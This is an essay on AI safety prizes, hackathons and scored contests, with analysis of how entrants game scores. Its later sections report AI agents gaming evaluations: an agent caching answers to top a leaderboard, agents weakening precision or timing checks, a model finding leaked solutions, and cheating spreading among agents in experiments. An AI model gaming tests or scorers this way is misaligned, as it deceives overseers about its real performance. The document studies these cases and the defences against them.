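But a contest is an unreliable way to identify talent. The Alignment Research Center warned that many interesting entries had missed its standard and that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of an idea's value. Some people will still conclude from losing that their ideas are poor. If a promising beginner spends 25 hours on an entry, gets no useful feedback and gives up, the prize has driven away the kind of person it was supposed to attract. After the AI Alignment Prize, Slepnev came to think that rewarding the best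 work was the wrong way to help newcomers, who need small, steady rewards rather than a slim chance at a large one. He suggested paying people to study and to mentor others.

The claim is testable, though no organiser seems to have tested it. Two years after a contest, an organiser could compare the entrants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If the judges admit that their close decisions were uncertain, the two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in how many went on to do alignment research would probably be due to the prize. This would measure only the effect of winning, so to learn whether the contest itself brought people in, the organiser would also have to ask entrants what they had been doing beforehand.

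### Paying laboratories to inspect each other

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a much larger offer from October 2026, which rewards an activity rather than an idea. SFC, a philanthropic organisation, is offering $5 million to $20 million in prize money to non-governmental bodies that get leading AI laboratories to help check each other's safety. The checks would cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as someone stealing it or the model escaping from its closed test environment.

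The investor Jaan Tallinn is putting in at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, matching every two dollars from other funders with one of his own. If other funders gave $10 million, the total would reach $20 million.

Each inspection would involve three organisations. An independent supervisor with experience of auditing AI would start the inspection and take responsibility for it on the public's behalf. A rival laboratory would work as the supervisor's contractor, supplying experts, computing and its own AI systems. The laboratory under inspection would have to consent. If two laboratories inspected each other, the supervisor would have to fill these roles separately for each inspection.

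The arrangement addresses a shortage, because few people outside the leading laboratories know enough about how they work to inspect one. But a supervisor could spend months negotiating and fail because either company refused, which is a big risk for a small non-profit if the money comes only at the end. Some payment in advance, like DARPA's to its finalists, would make it easier for such groups to take part.

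SFC can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but someone would still have to judge whether it was thorough. Two laboratories that will inspect each other have a reason to be lenient, while a laboratory that inspects a rival without being inspected in return has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. A good supervisor could correct for either bias, so choosing supervisors well may matter more than the size of the prize.

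## Hackathons in AI safety research

After the first AI Alignment Prize, Slepnev concluded that newcomers need small, steady rewards more than a slim chance at a large one. Hackathons come closer to offering such rewards than prizes do, because they take only a weekend and teams can get advice while they work. Apart Research, a small organisation that trains people to do AI safety research, has run them since November 2022.

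### One weekend in Bogotá

In 2026 Apart held a hackathon at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, with other teams joining online. Teams had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance.

A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá site. The site drew 179 applications, and 33 people arrived at a rented house on the Friday. Most of them had never done AI safety research. Some joined teams with people from different backgrounds whom they had just met.

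Beginners can spend much of a weekend installing software and working out how to send questions to a model. Organisers can prevent this by handing out starter code, a small working program that teams can adapt to their own idea. Apart's partners also give each team $400 of free computing.

The site's six speakers also served as mentors, and three more people gave advice online. The organiser scheduled the talks around lunch so that they wouldn't interrupt the research. On Sunday, which was a national election day, 24 people were still working. About 15 presented their projects that evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish writing. Of the original 33 people, 25 submitted reports, on 11 projects.

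Apart Research handled the judging of all 216 reports from the event, including those from teams that joined online. With that many reports, different reviewers read different ones, and some reviewers are harsher than others. At an earlier event, on ideas for safety start-ups, Apart chose the winners with a statistical model that corrected for this. For example, a 4 from a reviewer whose average mark is 3 should count for more than a 4 from a reviewer whose average is 4.

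Apart named six winners and seven honourable mentions in 2026, and the Bogotá site took two of each. Apart had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so the Bogotá teams didn't have to outrank every other team to win. But three of the site's 11 projects also ranked in the top 5 percent of all 216. The organiser believed that Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend. This may have helped, but 11 projects are too few to tell.

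After a hackathon, Apart Research invites some teams to spend about two weeks turning their report into a polished blog post. The post is their application to the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks in which people plan a longer research project. The most promising then join a fellowship of four to six months and try to write a conference paper.

The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee and $310 per report. These figures exclude the prizes and judging, which Apart paid for, and the organiser's evenings and weekends. The organiser had a full-time job and found that time was scarcer than money or talent. After the event, people wanted to keep going, but nobody was free to help them full-time.

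### A safety track at a general hackathon

Georgia Tech's student AI safety group added a safety track to a general AI hackathon with about 350 participants, according to Yixiong, a co-director of the group. The task was to build tests for dangerous or otherwise interesting abilities in AI models.

Sixteen teams entered the track, but only six of their projects were solid and relevant. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so some submitted work that had little to do with safety. Yixiong estimated that about 100 people had at least attended a workshop or read about the track, and that 20 had engaged with it more seriously.

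Much of Yixiong's advice is about the first day, because people usually choose a track and an idea by the end of it. The group held talks during the event, and participants complained that the talks took time away from their projects. In hindsight, Yixiong would have set up a table where people checked in, and thought a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid projects. Some participants avoided the track because they wanted to use tools they already knew, and others didn't understand what to build. Yixiong recommends giving participants starter code and example projects, with as little to read as possible.

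A general hackathon reaches people who would never sign up for one on AI safety. But the safety track has to compete with easier tracks for their attention. Yixiong also found the main organisers hard to work with because they never really understood the safety track.

### What a team can finish in a weekend

Over one weekend at a 2024 Apart event on AI and democracy, a team of four studied how American federal agencies collect public comments on proposed rules. They used AI to write large numbers of realistic comments, and to forge a few that seemed to come from influential organisations. They also built a tool that put the forgeries on the organisations' letterhead. In a pilot experiment, they asked 38 people to tell fake comments from real ones, and many were unsure.

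The demonstration is convincing by itself, because anyone can look at the forged letters. The experiment is weaker evidence. If 38 people each answer one yes-or-no question and split evenly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the result can suggest that a problem exists but can't measure how big it is.

A weekend also suits work that divides into small, well-defined pieces. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, needs many tasks to test them on, and participants in Apart Research's hackathons have created hundreds of such tasks.

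Teams often try several things and write up the one that worked, but they rarely have time in a weekend to repeat the experiment on new data and check that the result wasn't luck. If a team makes ten comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant even if no real effect exists.

Teams also can't afford long training runs. At $2.50 an hour for a powerful graphics chip, $400 pays for 160 hours, enough to run about three chips all weekend. Planting the triggers in Jane Street's models took roughly 125 times as much computing time. Most teams therefore study models that others have already trained.

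A hackathon is also unlikely to produce a new theory. A participant might have a good idea over a weekend, but finding its flaws usually takes much longer, and judges have only a few pages to assess.

### From a weekend to a published paper

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier's team entered an Apart hackathon on interpretability in November 2022. They examined ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining the whole model. For example, ROME can make a model state that the Louvre is in Rome.

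The team found that the change also affected unrelated answers. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then turned to something unrelated, such as where Barack Obama was from, the edited model might answer "Rome". The standard test for damage to other facts did not detect this because its prompts did not mention the Louvre first. In their weekend report, the team proposed a harder test with prompts that did, and predicted that it would expose the problem.

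Members of the team then spent months checking whether they were right. With Esben Kran and Fazl Barez, who led Apart, they built the harder test and used it on several editing methods and models. The methods did much worse than on the old test. The paper appeared in 2023 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research. Apart Research lists Hoelscher-Obermaier's talk on the project as a product of its publishing programme, and he later reviewed hackathon entries.

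During the hackathon weekend, the participants found a striking example and guessed how general it was. Later work turned that guess into a result that other researchers could use. This case shows that a hackathon project can lead to usable research, but not how often that happens.

### Apart's results as a funnel

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants at 45 hackathons, 485 reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at other organisations. About one participant in 50 had become a fellow. There was about one placement for every 170 participants and one paper for every 22 reports.

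The share of participants who became fellows may understate how often hackathons lead to fellowships, because many people sign up and never finish anything. The 2024 event on democracy had 153 sign-ups, and about 60 of those people submitted a total of 23 projects. If other events had the same number of people per report, about 1,270 people wrote the 485 reports, counting repeat participants once for each report. The fellows would then be about 8 percent of those who finished, assuming they all came through the hackathons.

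Apart credits the 22 papers to its fellows, so the papers came from months of supported work as well as the hackathon weekends. The best known is DarkBench, a test of whether chatbots manipulate their users. It was among the about 1.8 percent of submissions that the machine-learning conference ICLR chose for talks in 2025. Apart deliberately drops most participants after the first stage so that it can spend more on the few who seem most promising.

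Apart put the cost of a hackathon at about $12,500, a place in the Studio at $1,000 and a fellowship at $5,000. At those rates, the 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would have cost about $1.1 million. That is about $51,000 per paper or $38,000 per placement, though the same money paid for both the papers and the placements. The real figures could easily be quite different, since the early programmes may have cost less and the estimate excludes donated computing and volunteers' time.

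These are also Apart's own figures, published in an appeal for donations, and Apart chose which success stories to tell. Some are specific, such as that of Sami Jawhar, who got a job at METR largely because of a hackathon project. But there is no comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Someone who gives up a weekend for AI safety is already unusually interested in it and might have found a job in the field anyway.

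Apart Research surveyed participants, who reported on average that the event had made them about 9 percent more likely to work in AI safety. But people often don't do what they expect to do, and Apart said in 2023 that it lacked the staff to follow every participant's career. Renan Araujo, who had run one of the hackathons and helped to fund more, valued them mainly for finding talent and was less sure about the quality of the research.

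Apart scores every report, so it could learn more from its records by comparing teams that narrowly got into the next stage with teams that narrowly missed it. Organisers of judged prizes could do the same.

### What happens to most projects

Independent research on hackathons in general suggests that few teams continue their projects. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) followed 592 projects from 73 events, most of them at universities, held in April and May 2018. The researchers checked whether each team kept changing its code on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work.

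About 35 percent of the projects had at least one change after the event. Only 17 percent were still active by the sixth day, and 3.6 percent, or about 21 projects, after five months. Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021) describes a larger study of 11,889 American student projects, in which 7 percent showed any activity six months later.

Teams were more likely to continue during the first week if they had started their code beforehand or if their projects used more technologies. Winners were more likely to continue than teams that won nothing, especially when prizes were scarce. The model implies that at an event with 20 teams, a winner's odds of continuing were about five times those of a team that won nothing if there were two prizes, and about two and a half times if there were ten. The prize may not have been the cause, because a good project is both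 more likely to win and more worth continuing.

These factors were poor predictors, however. When Nolte and colleagues tested their model on 99 projects it hadn't been trained on, it classified 76 correctly. Guessing that every team would stop would have been correct for 74.

Different factors mattered for the roughly 100 projects that lasted beyond the first week. These projects lasted longer if their team members had varied skills and already knew the technologies they were using. Nolte and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in skill diversity cut the risk of stopping by 71 percent, but scores ran only from 0 to 0.8, so no two teams could differ by a whole unit. A more typical difference of one standard deviation would cut the risk by about 20 percent.

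Projects also tended to last longer if their teams planned to find users or funding, but not if they planned to finish the program or add features. Projects that changed very frequently in the first week were slightly less likely to last, perhaps because their teams were polishing a demonstration instead of looking for someone who needed the program.

Other people sometimes take up a project after its team has stopped. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) reports on five teams in which about 70 percent of members intended to continue. None did, but two other groups already working on something similar planned to take over two of the projects. Across 22,183 hackathon projects, about a third of the pieces of code that teams wrote during the event later appeared in other projects.

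A research hackathon may lose less than these figures imply, because a short report can be useful even if nobody touches the code again. Teams may also move their work somewhere the researchers didn't look. But an organiser who wants papers or working tools should plan for the months after the event. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns that most participants may not want to continue, and advises organisers to find and support those who do. Apart's Studio and fellowship do roughly this.

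### How much a team should plan

*Minimal and Adaptive Coordination* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson, 2018) is a close study of 13 projects at hackathons where teams built devices for people with disabilities. Several teams compressed a company's usual product development process into a couple of days, coordinating fully throughout, and all of them failed. The only teams that built a working device had agreed on very little in advance and worked out the rest as they went.

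The sample of thirteen projects is small, and the teams chose their own way of working. Teams with harder problems may have planned more, which would make planning look less effective than it is. In related experiments, one of them in a laboratory, the Harvard researcher Andy Wu found that frequent meetings to reconsider goals helped people combine their work into something useful but made the work less novel.

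Research teams should probably be careful about applying this. A team can see whether a device works by switching it on, but a program can run without errors and still give a wrong result because two people defined a measurement differently. It may be enough to agree on the question and the measurement at the start and leave the rest open.

### Longer hackathons and AI-written entries

Some hackathons now last much longer than a weekend. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened one that lasted a month. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a list of ten mental abilities that they expect general intelligence to need. Participants had to design tests for five of these, including learning, attention and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. The organisers offered $200,000, half for the two best entries on each ability and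 half for four overall winners.

With so much time and money, this was closer to a judged prize for benchmarks, like SafeBench, than to a weekend hackathon in Bogotá. But its organisers had to solve some of the same practical problems. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) explains that participants need free access to models, because people with little money couldn't pay several AI companies separately. Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmark products, also found that judging originality still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes effort.

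One overall winner was GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the company's researchers ran it on eight leading models. Google DeepMind followed with a three-week hackathon in November, offering $50,000 for everyday tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This brief is much narrower than the earlier hackathon's, and organisers can check part of each entry by giving the task to the models many times.

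AI can now do much of an entrant's work. The best account of how this affects an open event is OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, which describes an eight-week scored contest the company ran to train the best language model within tight limits on size and training time. It reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom mentioned using AI coding agents. The agents made it easier to try speculative ideas and easier for beginners to take part, but many submissions were small changes to entries that were already doing well. When an entry broke the rules and got a very good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it.

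On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to read, so it built an AI system to select the ones that needed human review. Staff could still check whether a record was real by rerunning the program. Hackathon judges usually can't check a written report this way, so a large number of plausible AI-written reports would be harder for them to handle, much as AI-written bug reports were for the maintainers of curl. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every one of the 216 reports from Apart's 2026 event, the reviews would take 216 hours in total, and ten times as many reports would take more than a year of full-time work for one person.

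Apart uses reports to judge who would make a good researcher, and AI also makes a good report weaker evidence of that. An organiser could ask the best teams to explain their work live and answer questions about why they chose each step. Someone who had used an agent would still do well if they understood the research, but would probably struggle if they had only submitted its output.

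## How entrants raise the score without solving the problem

A scoring program can rank thousands of entries that judges wouldn't have time to read, but it measures only what the organiser programmed it to measure. Entrants can get a high score without solving the problem by fitting an entry to the test cases, using leaked information about the answers, attacking the scoring program, or honestly meeting the target with something nobody needs.

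### Climbing a leaderboard with coin tosses

Entrants can overfit to a public leaderboard without any skill or even a look at the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how someone could climb one by submitting random guesses.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 10,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. A typical sheet gets 5,000 answers right, give or take 50. Whenever a sheet scores under half, the entrant reverses every answer on it, which puts it over half. The average sheet now has about 5,040 right answers. The entrant then takes a majority vote of the 400 sheets on each question and submits the result.

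Each sheet has a 50.4 percent chance of being right on any one question, so on average 201.6 of the 400 votes are right. That number varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 10. A lead of 1.6 votes is therefore 0.16 standard deviations, which makes the majority right 56 percent of the time. With k sheets and n questions, the public score is about

Φ(0.8 × √(k / n))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) below the point x standard deviations above the mean. The true accuracy stays at 50 percent because the coin tosses contain no information about new questions.

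| Questions on the leaderboard | Random sheets | Public score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 56% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 52% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring answer sheets instead of reversing them, so it needs twice as many submissions for the same gain. At the time, Kaggle limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores it showed to five decimal places. On a test of 10,000 questions, a score rounded that way still reveals the exact number of right answers.

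### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by some margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, and the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough.

This defeats the coin-tosser because a random sheet rarely beats every sheet before it. Even with no margin, only six or seven of the 400 would do so, and the entrant would learn only those scores. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k) / n. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of k / n, which rises much faster as the number of submissions, k, increases.

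A version for real contests sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old one. If a new entry changes whether 400 of the 10,000 answers are right, it needs a net gain of more than 20 right answers before the leaderboard shows any improvement. An honest entrant with a real improvement worth ten answers would see no change in score.

That drawback seems to be small in practice. Blum and Hardt recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using 1,785 submissions, and found only a few swaps among the top ten. They also used the private data to test whether the entry with the best public score was better than the next nine. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from it. So luck played a large part in the order near the top, even though nobody had attacked the leaderboard.

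The Ladder isn't completely secure. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the information in each new best score. As a fix, it proposes adding some noise by calculating the published score on a random resample of the test cases, but this also makes the feedback noisier for honest entrants.

### Why real contests show little overfitting

Although coin tosses can gain six points, public scores on Kaggle have mostly agreed with scores on the private test sets. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which checked 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, for inflated scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally moved together.

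Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting among the top tenth of entries, which usually had the most chance to adapt to the public test cases. In one contest with more than 24,000 submissions, the public scores of these entries were about one percentage point too high. The contests with large gaps between public and final scores mostly had some other fault. One had only 90 public test cases, and another took all its test data from the brain recordings of seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also found that in some contests the organisers hadn't divided the cases randomly between the public and final tests, and entrants had exploited the difference. They suggest using at least 10,000 test cases.

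Both findings can be true because Blum and Hardt worked out what an attacker could do, while Roelofs and colleagues measured what people did. The attack would be pointless on Kaggle because the private test set decides who wins, and the coin-tosser would score 50 percent on it.

Honest entrants change a working program and keep the change if the score clearly improves, rather than submitting hundreds of unrelated guesses. Blum and Hardt point out that this in effect applies the Ladder to their own work. Many entrants also use the same standard software, so their programs tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand submissions therefore give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to fit the test cases.

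### Publishing the best of many variants

Overfitting is more tempting when there is no private test at the end. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and AI companies like to advertise high ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

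Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. In one test, two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' ratings had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, chance alone gives the ratings a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average be rated about 20 points too high. Meta's 27 versions presumably weren't identical, so some of its gain from choosing among them may have come from picking a better model.

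Companies with more models on Arena also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

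Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, so they have a stake in the site's rules. But the test with identical copies is simple enough for anyone to repeat. The researchers want the site to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The site could also discard the votes a company used to choose its best version and collect new ones, though this would take more of its volunteers' time.

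### Answers the organiser left behind

Entrants can raise their score by finding the answers instead of solving the problems. Poolside, a company that makes AI models for programming, saw this while training its model Laguna M.1. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, jumped by 20 percent over a weekend to about 64 percent. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but its scores on other tests hadn't jumped. The model had found the official solutions in the history of changes stored with the test's files.

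Poolside removed the stored history. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the official versions of all four agent tests Poolside used had a weakness like this, either because of the stored history or because a model could look up solutions on the web.

A leak into a model's training data is harder to find and can't be deleted afterwards. ARC Prize noticed signs of one in 2025 when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Commercial models receive the coloured grids as tables of numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or explain which number meant which colour. The model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. It had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC puzzles in its training data.

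This doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours and have been online for years. ARC Prize was concerned that the hidden puzzles were too similar to the public ones, so a model trained on many public puzzles might do well on the hidden ones without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised scores.

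### Software built for one game

People can also build their own knowledge of a test into a harness, the software around a model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced ARC Prize's video games, describes a harness from Duke University that its builders had tailored by hand to a game they knew. On a version of that game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with the harness. On a game the builders did not know, the model scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

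The paper distinguishes preparing for particular games from preparing for this type of game in general, for example by training on thousands of imitations. Testing on hidden games detects only preparation for particular games. ARC Prize therefore doesn't allow harnesses in its official ranking of commercial models and says that nobody should treat scores on the 25 public games as a measure of progress.

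On the other side, *Schema* (2026) describes a harness for exploring unfamiliar environments and argues from results on the public games that leading models can already understand such environments if they have the right tools. Some harnesses are clearly general, since a place to keep notes and a way to run code would help with many tasks besides games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize itself expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. A fair test of a harness would use new kinds of task that its builders didn't know about when they finished it.

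### Attacks on the scoring program

In July 2026 an entry took first place in a coding contest without doing the required calculation while the clock was running. The contest, on a leaderboard run by the programming community GPU MODE, was for the fastest code on a particular NVIDIA chip for eigendecomposition, a standard calculation on tables of numbers. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes what happened and is by Twinkle, the AI agent that wrote the entry for its owner, Matt.

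The scoring program checked each entry's answers on some inputs, then timed the entry on the same inputs. Twinkle's entry saved its answers during the check and returned them during the timed run. It took 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for second place, and all its answers were correct.

Matt saw the score and asked how it was possible. Twinkle's fastest version that did the calculation each time took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long as the shortcut. The false result later disappeared from the ranking, leaving Matt with an entry in 27th place. Twinkle had spent days on the mathematics before trying the shortcut. Saving answers does not make new calculations faster, though Twinkle notes that it would be sensible in a service that often receives the same request.

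Such attacks are common enough that organisers have to plan for them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another test of fast code for graphics chips, rejected 589 entries written by AI agents, or 14.5 percent of the total. The most common trick was to calculate less precisely than the task required. Others interfered with the timing functions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five tests of AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, given only the task description.

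### How cheating spreads between agents

Cheating also spreads when AI agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

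In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same model into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A further experiment traced most of this increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated.

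Rejecting the cheats didn't stop agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which let through only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. They could see that the cheat had failed review, but they could also see working code that passed the faulty test.

Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially if they came before any cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Cheating also varied a lot by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

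Vaid's agents weren't competing for a prize, and no honest solution could pass their test, which is rare in a contest. But something similar happened in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, where agents copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules. An organiser who publishes entries during a contest should probably hide the invalid ones rather than just mark them as rejected. The organiser would then have to explain the rule some other way, since entrants also learn what isn't allowed from rejected entries.

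### The Netflix Prize

Even if nobody cheats and the test cases stay secret, the sponsor may not want the winning entry. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a system that could predict how many stars a customer would give a film with 10 percent less error than its own. It released about 100 million past ratings and kept others hidden.

Netflix scored entries by their root mean squared error. Its own system scored 0.9525 stars, and a winner had to cut that by 10%, to 0.8572. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 0.8567 on ratings that hadn't counted towards the public leaderboard. Another team matched that score but won nothing because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

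The winners had met the target fairly, but Netflix never used their full system, which combined the predictions of hundreds of models. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on recommendations at Netflix, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work needed to run the system. The business had also changed. Customers were now streaming films, so Netflix could learn from what they watched and when they stopped. Predicting a star rating was only a small part of choosing what to show them.

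The 10 percent improvement required to win the Netflix Prize amounted to less than a tenth of a star. Someone choosing a film needs a few good suggestions near the top of the list, and a system can predict ratings slightly better without changing those suggestions much.

Netflix got two useful methods out of its contest, both from an entry that won a smaller progress prize in 2007. It adapted them to handle billions of ratings and put them into its live recommendation system. The entry combined 107 methods, but these two provided much of its accuracy, so Netflix might have done better with a lower target and a limit on the complexity of entries.

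### Defences and what they cost

| How the score rises | Main defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the test cases | New cases for the final ranking, and a cap on submissions | Making the cases, and less feedback for honest entrants |
| Using leaked information | New cases that have never been online | They have to differ from the old ones, and can leak once used |
| Attacking the scoring program | Code review, and new inputs for every measurement | Staff time, extra computing and false accusations |
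| Meeting the target with something nobody needs | Human judgement before payment | Experts' time, and less certainty for entrants |

A computer could cheaply generate new test cases for the White-Box Estimation Challenge, where some entries seemed to be tuned to the public networks. But new test cases are expensive if people have to make them. A test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions measures accuracy to within about one percentage point, and halving that error takes 40,000 questions. If an expert charges $2 to answer each question, the extra 30,000 cost $60,000. Twinkle recommends a new input for every timed run in a speed contest, ideally in a fresh process so that an entry can't carry anything over from earlier runs. This makes scoring slower and more complicated.

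A cap on submissions takes the organiser almost no effort to set. The coin-tosser's gain grows with the square root of the number of sheets, so cutting the limit from 400 to 100 halves it, from about six percentage points to three. But the cap slows honest entrants too. It probably hurts beginners most, because experienced teams can build good tests of their own. An entrant can get around a cap by opening several accounts, so the organiser has to check identities.

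*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes three contests for fast code that received 182,798 entries in 32 days. Reviewing each entry by hand for five minutes would have taken more than 15,000 hours. The contests instead used fixed rules, a check for speeds that the hardware couldn't physically reach, and an AI judge whose confident findings became new fixed rules. The share of entries detected cheating fell from 3.45 percent to 0.37 percent after the contests added these checks, though the real share could have been higher because some cheating may have gone undetected.

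Automatic review also flags honest entries, and the rarer cheating is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a checker catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest entries. If 3.45 percent of entries are cheats, about 23 percent of the flagged entries are honest. If only 0.37 percent are cheats, about 74 percent of the flagged entries are honest. *reward hacking false positives*, a programmer's blog post, describes how a contest's system blocked an entry after the author added an ordinary performance setting, even though an AI review had just judged the code legitimate. An organiser therefore needs people to hear appeals, and should read the likely winners' code before paying them.

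These checks would not have helped Netflix, because the winning entry's only fault was that it was too much trouble to use. Netflix could have asked its engineers to try the leading entries on real customers before it chose a winner, but a team that had worked for nearly three years towards a published target score would reasonably object if a panel could then refuse to pay. It would be fairer to set practical limits in the rules from the start, such as a maximum running time on a stated machine, and to offer a separate judged prize for the most useful idea.

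## Problems that contests leave out

Contests can also lead researchers to spend less time on problems without a score, because working on a scored problem can earn them money or attention. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the score measures exactly what the sponsor wanted.

### Forty hours and two tasks

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how strong this effect can be. One of its examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

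Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week between raising a model's score on a safety test and working out whether the test measures anything important, and finds the two tasks equally pleasant. On a fixed salary, the researcher doesn't mind how the hours are split, so an employer can simply ask for 20 hours of each.

Now the employer adds a bonus of $1 for each hour's worth of progress on the score. The researcher gives up a dollar for every hour spent on the other task, so they spend all 40 hours on the score. A $100 bonus would have the same effect, because the researcher had no reason to prefer the unscored task.

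Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the project is worth nothing if the unscored task doesn't get done. If the project's value were the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, the bonus would reduce that value from 400 to zero. The employer should then pay a fixed salary and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but not care or good advice, and a builder in a hurry would provide less of both.

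The extreme result depends on the researcher being completely indifferent between the tasks. Most people who go into alignment research presumably care about some of it for its own sake. Suppose another hour on either task is worth $40 to the researcher at the start of the week, and a dollar less for each hour already spent on that task. Without a bonus, the researcher splits a 40-hour week evenly between the two. A bonus of $10 an hour for the scored task moves only five hours to it from the other task, and moving all 20 takes a bonus of $40 an hour.

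The two tasks may also help each other. If each hour spent understanding the test makes the scored work 5 percent more productive, even someone who cares only about the score should spend 10 of their 40 hours on understanding, because the other 30 then produce as much progress as 45 would have otherwise. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a bonus for the measured task is more worthwhile when doing one task makes the other easier.

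Unlike a bonus, a public contest also attracts people who would never have done the unscored work. Suppose a prize gets 100 outsiders to spend 50 hours each on a scored problem, and ten alignment researchers to move 100 hours each to it from unscored problems. The scored problem gains 6,000 hours, 1,000 of which come from the unscored problems. The field is worse off only if an hour of the unscored work was worth more than six hours of the scored work. That is possible, since few people can do the unscored work, but nobody seems to have measured how much time AI safety contests take from it.

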